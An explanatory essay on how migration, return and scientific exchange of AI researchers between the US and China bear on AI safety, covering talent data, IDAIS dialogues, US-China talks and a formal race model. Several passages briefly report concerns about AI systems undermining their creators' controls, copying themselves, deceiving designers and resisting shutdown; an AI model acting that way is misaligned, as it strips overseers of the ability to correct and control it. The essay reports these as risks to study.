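# Whether open international flows of AI researchers help or hurt AI safety

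## Three kinds of movement, and where AI researchers go

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers take a first degree in one country and a doctorate in another, then stay abroad to work or go home. They also meet at conferences and write papers with colleagues on other continents. This movement matters to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control.

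People who care about AI safety disagree about whether open movement of researchers helps it. Some think that scientists who work together across borders build the shared understanding of risk that any safety agreement between states would need. Others favor concentrating a large share of the world's top AI researchers in a few labs, mostly in the United States. They argue that if the people able to build the most dangerous systems work under one government, that government can slow them down. Critics expect this concentration to speed up progress in those labs and make rivals hurry to catch up.

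### Migration, return and exchange

People disagree partly because "movement" can mean three things. Migration is a lasting move to work in another country. Return is a move home after study or work abroad. Exchange covers visits, conferences, joint papers and dialogues that don't change where researchers are based.

Kaiming He's career is an example of migration. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国*, traces it from Tsinghua University through a doctorate in Hong Kong to Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. There he and his co-authors wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a technique now used in nearly every generative AI model. He is now a professor at MIT and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind. The paper was already public, but his move took his future work out of China, along with his tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working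 together and that papers and code do not convey.

Yang Zhilin, by contrast, studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and went back to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. His return strengthened a competitor to the American labs, and it also put someone with American co-authors in charge of a Chinese lab.

NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, is an example of exchange. Chinese researchers and companies had a prominent place at its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A scientist who flies in from Shanghai, presents a paper and flies home doesn't change either country's workforce, as a migrant would. Neither does a delegate to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss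 the risks. But exchange can lead to migration. A graduate student from Toronto stopped at the San Diego booth of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and a conversation like that can end in a job abroad.

A border open to one kind of movement is usually open to the others, but their effects can be opposite. Migration to the United States tends to lengthen the American lead, while researchers returning home tend to shorten it. A lead is how much sooner one developer or country reaches a capability than the next. Exchange may not change the lead unless the visitors trade technical secrets.

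### What could count as helping safety

"Helps safety" needs the same unpacking, because it could mean any of four things:

- more and better safety research;
- more time before dangerous systems exist;
- less race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get there first;
- a better chance of agreement between states.

The same move can help AI safety by one measure and hurt it by another. Suppose two researchers leave a Chinese university for a frontier lab in San Francisco, one that trains the most capable AI models of its day. One researcher studies how to control such models and does better work with access to them. The other makes the models more capable, which shortens the time before dangerous systems exist. Hiring them extends the lab's lead, so it may feel able to spend a few more weeks on testing, but their former colleagues in China may feel they have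 no time to spare for it.

Movement can also affect safety through employers. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, point out that where researchers are willing to live affects their bargaining power, and therefore what employers must offer them on ethics and governance. An engineer whose visa depends on the employer has less room to refuse a project than one who can take a job elsewhere.

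### Where researchers come from and where they work

Most of what outsiders know about these flows comes from one method. The think tank MacroPolo sampled authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, used the country of each author's first degree as a rough sign of origin, and recorded where the author went to graduate school and worked. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses NeurIPS authors to represent the top tier of the field because the conference is selective, having accepted about a fifth of submissions in 2019 and a quarter in 2022.

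MacroPolo closed in 2025. Its method lives on in Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, with a sample of more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. The table joins the two series, with some of the earlier figures from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
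|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figures are ranges because Sheehan and Zhuang report slightly different shares than the Carnegie Endowment does. The two accounts differ by four points on the same conference, so the figures are approximate, but that gap is small compared with the change since 2019.

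China trained a much larger part of the field, and more of the people it trained worked at home, but few outsiders joined them. Multiplying the 2025 shares implies that authors with a Chinese first degree who work in China make up about 39% of the whole sample, which leaves only two points of China's 41% for everyone else. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the visa for scientists and generous grants that the country has introduced, but so far China's AI workforce is overwhelmingly its own graduates. Carnegie Endowment found 30 authors of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China, compared with 46 in 2022.

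These figures are stocks, which change slowly, so a country can still have a great many foreign researchers long after new ones stop coming. Carnegie Endowment credits the United States with a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025", but that number adds up moves made over whole careers. It is very close to the difference, within the sample, between the number of authors who work in the country and the number who took a first degree there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead tracks the yearly inflow, and reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year alone, so about half of the whole decline came in that one year.

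Some researchers move to neither power. The number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany in 2025, to more than 17,000, and by 87% in the Netherlands, according to figures from the Berlin think tank Interface in Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*. Europe did poorly on the NeurIPS measure over the same period. The most likely reason for the difference is that Interface counts engineers, most of whom never write a conference paper.

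### Who went home, and who never left

The last row of the table mixes people who never left China with people who came back. To find out how many researchers leave the United States after settling there, Sheehan and Zhuang returned to MacroPolo's original sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at a US institution at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

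That rate of staying is high, given that those years included a pandemic, visa trouble and a string of espionage cases against Chinese-born scientists, many of which collapsed. With 100 people, the figure could be off by about seven points either way. It also describes people who had made their choice by 2019, and newer cohorts seem to behave differently. In March 2026, The Economist analyzed the 2025 conference and found that 28% of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had gone back to China, up from 12% in 2019.

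The return rate also gives every departure equal weight. The ten who left for Chinese institutions included two start-up founders (one of them Yang), two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. If returning researchers affect the race mainly through people like these, a low return rate is less reassuring than it looks.

A more serious problem is that conference authors are a poor proxy for the staff of labs that publish little, which are the labs that matter most for safety. Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion and many Chinese companies publish freely, as The Economist notes, while leading American talent increasingly works in secretive labs. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies. Any of them whose employer stops publishing will drop out of the next sample, even if they haven't moved. So part of the American decline in the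 table may be due to researchers who no longer publish, and the rising rate of return may be inflated for the same reason.

The limited data from inside those labs differs from the conference data and varies between labs. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though that list included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked roster, half the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" lab came from China. None of these counts separates people who work on safety from the rest, so they are far more relevant to time and race pressure than to the amount of safety research.

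DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model startled American competitors in January 2025, is easier to study because it names its contributors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held a US affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, covering seven papers and 356 authors, found that nearly the same share, 145 of 271 (53.5%), had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

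The true share may be higher. The original study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current American employers of DeepSeek authors, which suggests that the catalogue matched some of them to other people with the same name. But the pool includes data annotators and business staff, and the 31 people who worked on every paper seem more travelled, since only ten of them fall in the group that never left. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true, because a year abroad as a visiting student creates a foreign affiliation but no degree.

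Zegart and Johnston's sample does not support their conclusion that America trains such people and fails to keep them. It includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so most of those with American experience had naturally gone back, and it leaves out the graduates who stayed at Google. The 2019 cohort is the better guide to how many leave. DeepSeek does show that a lab can come close to the frontier with a staff mostly trained at home. That limits what the United States could achieve by keeping every Chinese graduate or by turning them all away. It also makes exchange more important, because a researcher who has never worked abroad has few other ways to get to know foreign colleagues.

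### Joint papers between the United States and China

Joint papers are the best-documented form of exchange. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, examined nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The share of American papers with Chinese co-authors rose, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell slightly after 2017. Both shares count the same joint papers, but they moved in opposite directions because China's total output grew faster.

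Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, makes this argument for Chinese science as a whole. Between 2018 and 2025, China's yearly publications rose from about 604,000 to 1.31 million, and papers with only Chinese authors rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. These counts imply that internationally co-authored papers also grew, from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share of the total fell from 23% to 18%. Wagner found that the share fell by three to six percentage points in computer science and engineering, and by eight to 24 in psychology and the health professions. If Western research-security rules had caused the decline, it should have been largest in sensitive fields such as computer science and engineering.

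So a falling share is poor evidence of withdrawal. But Wagner's figures cover all partner countries, and growth at home cannot explain why Chinese scientists choose some foreign partners over others. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) tests that choice directly by comparing the world's network of AI co-authorship with random versions in which each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total of international collaborations. The number of papers American and Chinese authors wrote together grew between 2000 and 2021, but it lagged further and further behind the number expected from the random networks. This gap began to grow in the 2000s, well before the restrictions that followed 2018, so they cannot have started it.

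Policy may have added to the drift since then, but nobody has yet separated the effects of visas, the pandemic and suspicion. As Wagner concedes, when fear prevents a partnership there is no paper to count, so the published record gives only a lower bound on policy's effect.

The American and Chinese research communities still have ties to some of the same countries. During the period Gallo and colleagues studied, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China.

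## Does scientific exchange help countries cooperate on AI safety?

Supporters of exchange expect it to make agreement between states more likely. They reason that scientists who meet come to agree on the risks and take that view home to their governments and labs, and that governments whose advisers already agree find it easier to make a deal.

### Do scientists who meet come to agree?

The best-known meetings of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They are a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries, held alongside or in place of talks between governments. Four computer scientists founded the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI labs, runs the meetings. Scientists and governance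 experts meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they also presented their statements to officials or other policymakers.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross; registration of the largest models and training runs |
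| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans shared between states; a strong safety case before developers deploy powerful models; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations; verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate them; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

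The red lines are the most concrete of these requests. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Systems also should not be able to consistently mislead their designers about whether they might cross one of the other lines. Sixteen months later, in Shanghai, the scientists warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls, so agreeing on a red line had not kept developers away from it.

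By the London meeting, the subject had shifted to misuse by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. Neither government wants to protect such people, so rivals can discuss this threat more easily than the Beijing red lines, which would restrict each country's own labs.

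The Singapore Consensus covers research rather than policy. The Singapore government gathered scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to list the most important open problems in AI safety. The second list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 list covered assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them once deployed. The 2026 list adds preparing society for failures that these measures don't prevent. All four IDAIS founders sit on the steering committee, so IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus aren't independent evidence that scientists agree.

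The statements are also weaker evidence of persuasion than they look, because people who dismiss the risks rarely travel abroad to discuss them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that leading Chinese academics had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting. To show that meetings change minds, someone would have to ask the participants what they thought before and after.

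Some disagreements have continued despite the meetings. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, has publicly challenged Bengio over open models, which anyone can download. Bengio warns that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe, while Fu argues that openness makes problems easier to find. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so her position fits her country's commercial interest.

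Scientists' views can also converge when they read the same work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 policy discussion whose participants saw views of AI risk converging, partly because of two international scientific reports. Bengio had a leading role in both reports, and three Chinese scientists helped oversee one of them, so the reports are also a form of scientific exchange, though one that requires few visas.

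### Do they take that view home?

The meetings produced common wording, some of which later appeared in documents from Chinese organizations. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its Venice meeting, called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Five months later a new Chinese body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris with a document that included both requests in nearly the same words. In July 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework for developers with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits.

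CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, trace it to Chinese experts' foreign contacts. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced their institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of such institutes with a panel, and several Chinese panelists were enthusiastic about China having its own. Several groups competed for the role before a coalition of existing institutions launched CnAISDA in February 2025. Its leading figures included Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council. Both had signed IDAIS statements.

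So the second step has happened at least once, but how much the state took on is less clear. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 people and £50 million a year. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, though some of its member institutions do. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it largely to have a place in global discussions.

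Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, made a stronger claim in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release about the Venice meeting. He said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in making policy, but he didn't name any policies. Chinese officials have become more explicit about the risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". It also quotes a September 2026 framework in which China's main AI standards body discusses deception and resistance to shutdown.

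But the idea reached the Chinese government before IDAIS existed. In 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue called for AI to always remain under human control. The dialogues can't have introduced the concern, though they may have made it more specific and respectable.

AI companies' safety commitments are a second example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers pledged to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. By the end of the year, a Chinese industry alliance had released its own commitments, signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count this as an international idea that spread because it suited China's own interests.

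Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks Western researchers have mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared aims. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", and Colville argues that the Communist Party's goals tightly constrain what scientists and companies can do in the name of either. Standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the safety commitments contributed to these standards.

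Colville gives good reason to check what "AI safety" means in any Chinese document. But a government can both censor chatbots and fear losing control of them. Scientists also don't need to be independent of the Party to warn it. Xi has praised Yao in a public letter, so the Party is probably more likely to listen to him than to a dissident. The scientists' lack of independence matters more if the Party's interests change, because they could not then publicly hold it to what they had signed.

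Concordia AI tries to keep information moving in both directions between summits. It publishes an English-language newsletter on Chinese policy and research, AI Safety in China, and a yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models independently of their developers. Its early 2026 results showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That July, Concordia held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Bengio and Xue spoke alongside Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia staff also helped write the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

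This work lets foreigners check what Chinese labs and officials are doing without relying on either government's account. That could reduce the pressure to race if some of it comes from a belief that the other side ignores safety, though bad test results could also confirm that belief.

### Do governments then find agreement easier?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The governments held no more formal talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva.

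Scientists kept meeting throughout the freeze, in Venice, Singapore, Shanghai and London. Other unofficial talks also continued, including a dialogue on the digital economy in which American and Chinese participants agreed on recommendations for their governments (National Committee on US-China Relations [NCUSCR], 2025). None of this was enough to restart official talks.

The obstacles to cooperation were political. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that China at first gave the subject a "cold shoulder", partly out of anger at export controls. The official says China became willing to talk when it saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose. The Trump administration then dismissed AI safety altogether. Scientists play no part in this explanation, and better contacts in Beijing could not have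 changed the Trump administration's position.

The freeze ended when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two leaders agreed to a government dialogue on AI. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The scientists in London had signed a warning about much the same threat a month earlier. Their warning may not have influenced the officials, since both groups may have been reacting to the same events. That week a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

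During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of AI talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). As of mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days after that article appeared, Trump opposed global AI rules at a summit in Shenzhen, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

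These agreements are narrow. The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories wanted, but the governments have announced nothing like the independent audits or safety cases the signatories also wanted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, one of the experts whose views Wagner and Lindblad collected, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and work on common terms.

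Exchange could be most useful for that kind of work. It didn't make the governments want to talk, but once they do, they need people who understand the same tests and use terms the same way. The Geneva delegations lacked that shared understanding.

Chris McGuire is more skeptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless Washington combines narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. If so, agreement among scientists matters much less than bargaining power. But the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China throughout the freeze in talks, so pressure alone doesn't explain why they resumed in 2026 either.

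### Does safety exchange leak capabilities?

American policymakers also worry that cooperating on safety would help China build more dangerous AI. The worry is reasonable because safety research and capabilities research overlap. For example, training models on human feedback began largely as a way to make AI do what people want, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Testing whether a model can help someone build a pathogen requires knowledge of how to build one. A visitor who spends a year in a foreign lab picks up tacit knowledge that the lab didn't mean to share. Even a test result alone reveals how far a rival has got, and in one formal model of an AI race, knowing this can make the race more dangerous.

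Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Should Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of cooperating depends on the topic. They ask whether working together in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They consider verification methods and shared protocols well suited to cooperation.

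Verification lets one state check another's claims, for example about the size of a training run, ideally without seeing the model itself. Joint work is especially useful here because neither side would trust a checking method the other had built alone. Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident, that developers can follow without revealing how their models work.

This answers the objection for those topics, but not where the need is most urgent. The London signatories were most worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and detailed tests of those abilities are among the riskiest things to share. Casper and Mindermann make a similar exception, describing safety research as often a mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so the people sorting the topics include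 some who organize the exchange.

The leakage objection is stronger for some kinds of exchange than for others. Scientists have many chances to pass on something useful during a long stay in a lab, but few while drafting a public statement over three days.

### Who comes to the meetings

Both Chinese founders of IDAIS studied and worked in the United States before taking jobs in China. Yao earned doctorates at Harvard and Illinois and taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang earned a doctorate at George Washington University and worked in American industrial labs before joining Microsoft's new lab in Beijing.

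Among the people who signed at Oxford, Beijing or Venice, 17 were based in mainland China. At least six of them had spent years studying or working in the United States: Yao, Zhang, Xue, the computer scientist Zhang HongJiang, the entrepreneur Edward Tian and the young researcher He Tianxing. Zhou, whose lab co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, had worked for IBM in New York. These returnees are a minority of the signatories, but they are prominent among those who convene the meetings and have influence with the government. Among the other signatories, Zeng Yi, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks, trained in China, and some of the younger ones earned their doctorates in Britain.

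Chinese companies still take part in international work on AI safety. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus in a personal capacity, so exit controls (a state's limits on its own citizens' travel abroad) had not cut these companies off from this work. The Consensus lists no contributors from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of the labs whose views on safety matter most.

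Scientific exchange depends partly on researchers who earlier moved abroad and returned. Yao and Zhang could bring the two sides together because they had worked for years with people on both. More than half of DeepSeek's researchers have no recorded foreign affiliation, so if labs like it supply the next generation of senior Chinese scientists, fewer of them will have such ties. The Beijing signatories proposed visiting-researcher programs, which could create new ties, but long visits are also the form of exchange most likely to leak capabilities.

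## The case that concentration in US labs makes restraint easier

Official dialogue with China is slow, so some people who worry about advanced AI want concentration in the United States as a fallback that would not need China's consent.

*Strategic High Skill Immigration*, a December 2017 essay from the forum LessWrong, makes this case. It ranks cooperation between states above concentration, but gives several reasons cooperation may fail. AI brings economic as well as military advantages, so a country gives up more by limiting AI than by limiting missiles. A country can also run many AI systems without anyone noticing, whereas a nuclear test is hard to hide. AI may also change faster than diplomats can rewrite agreements. The essay compares talent to uranium, although researchers can choose to leave a country. If one country had held all the uranium before the atomic bomb, it argues, the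 others would have had less reason to start a nuclear arms race.

The argument needs four premises:

- migration widens the American lead;
- a wider lead lowers race pressure;
- one state can regulate the labs on its soil more easily than several states can agree on limits;
- the labs, or their government, will spend the lead on safety.

### How migration could widen the lead

*The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent* (Neufeld, 2024) argues that recruiting scientists from abroad gives the United States an edge over China that it risks wasting. A version of the concentration argument from the same year estimates the waste. US law offers about 40,000 green cards (permanent residence permits) a year in each of three categories for skilled workers and caps any one country's share at 7%, which leaves about 8,400 for Chinese citizens. American universities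 produce roughly 38,000 Chinese graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. By this count, about 30,000 of them must eventually take their training home.

The count overstates the loss of AI talent. It covers every technical field, and it leaves out graduates who marry Americans or spend many years on temporary visas. The strongest AI researchers have mostly found a way to stay, as the 2019 conference cohort did. More green cards might do more to attract researchers who haven't decided whether to come than to keep people like them.

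The 2024 version pairs open immigration with tighter security at the labs. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the government put frontier models under these rules, a lab would need a license before a Chinese citizen could work on them, and officials could make the license depend on a background check. Newcomers not covered by a license would work elsewhere in the technology industry.

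This condition is mainly a defense against espionage, but it also means the lead grows more by slowing Chinese labs than by speeding up American ones. A Chinese researcher who writes advertising software in California no longer works for a Chinese lab and does little to help an American one, though they may free someone else to work at the frontier.

*Strategic High Skill Immigration* offers a precedent for a lead that grows because the other country slows down. The many scientists who emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed didn't noticeably speed up American science, but losing them probably slowed research at home. This is only one case, and frontier labs would probably put new arrivals to work faster than American universities did in the 1990s, because they compete hard for AI researchers.

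### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal support for the idea that a lead makes developers safer. It models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is high, but when *µ* is low, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

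A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, before the runner-up would overtake it.

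In this model, a bigger lead makes the winner safer. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 gives 60%. Halving enmity while keeping the lead at 0.2 also lowers the risk to 60%. Trust between rivals can therefore reduce the risk as much as a bigger lead can, and a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged.

The number of teams matters too. With *µ* and *e* both set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

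| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team's precautions matter only if it wins. One team among five expects to lose anyway, so it gives up little by taking risks. If all teams' capabilities are public, adding teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. The average gap between first and second falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

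However, adding teams can lower the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to prefer few developers. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome.

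The table also shows that knowing capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Two teams ignorant of capabilities both choose a safety level of one half. Once capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the teams, which averages only a third. A few leaders are far enough ahead to be careful, but more have a rival close behind. Joint testing with a rival carries this risk, though exchange may still help if it reduces enmity by more than it intensifies the race. The ignorant case is also far from current practice, since labs publish test scores and can try each other's products.

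The model supports the case for concentration less than it first seems to. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, whereas migrants to the United States spread out among competing labs and sometimes start new ones. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* itself notes that 24 of the top 50 venture-backed American start-ups in 2011 had at least one foreign co-founder. If immigration removes one Chinese team but creates two American ones, the total number of teams goes up.

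The model also gives the leader no reason to hurry except competition from the runner-up. Real labs earn money from each release, so a lab with a long lead may still prefer to ship early. The model assumes that teams want to spend a lead on safety, so it can't show that a real lab would.

It is also unclear whether a distant runner-up would stay careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race where unsafe development was faster and paid better. They often chose it, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and being behind made them more likely to do so. An experimental game is very different from a government deciding how to run a national AI program. But if real followers behave similarly, a wider lead could make the leader safer and the follower more reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in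 *Against racing to AGI*, also expect a country that races to make its opponents more likely to race.

### What a longer lead buys

The numbers here are invented to illustrate how migration affects timing. Suppose that without migration, an American leader would reach a dangerous capability in 36 months and a Chinese follower in 42, and that migration speeds up the leader by three months and slows down the follower by two. The last row adds the security rules from the 2024 proposal and assumes they work perfectly, so newcomers don't speed up the frontier at all.

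| | Leader could arrive | Follower arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No migration | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| Migration into the leading lab | Month 33 | Month 44 | 11 months |
| Migration, but not into frontier work | Month 36 | Month 44 | 8 months |

Migration into the leading lab nearly doubles its lead, but it also lets the lab reach the dangerous capability three months sooner, so the lab has to wait three months just to return to the original date. If it uses its whole lead, it can wait until month 44, compared with month 42 without migration. Migration therefore delays the capability by at most two months, entirely because it slows the follower.

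The larger gain is that the leader can hold back for up to 11 months, rather than six, when it could finish the system. Those months are probably worth more to safety researchers than the same time earlier on, because they can study something close to the final system. Keeping newcomers out of frontier work gives a shorter lead, but it never makes the danger arrive sooner.

If a second American lab is one month behind the first, the leader can wait only a month on its own before the second lab overtakes it. It can therefore wait only until month 34, which is still two months earlier than if nobody had migrated. The leader can use the other ten months of its lead over China only if an agreement or a law holds both American labs back.

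The real lead seems to be about the same size. As of December 2026, the best open models are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate their lead. The second American lab is realistic too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies in an outright race for customers and investors.

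### Whether anyone would wait

In 2017, supporters of concentration could only guess whether the leading labs would want to slow down, but events in 2026 provided some evidence. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

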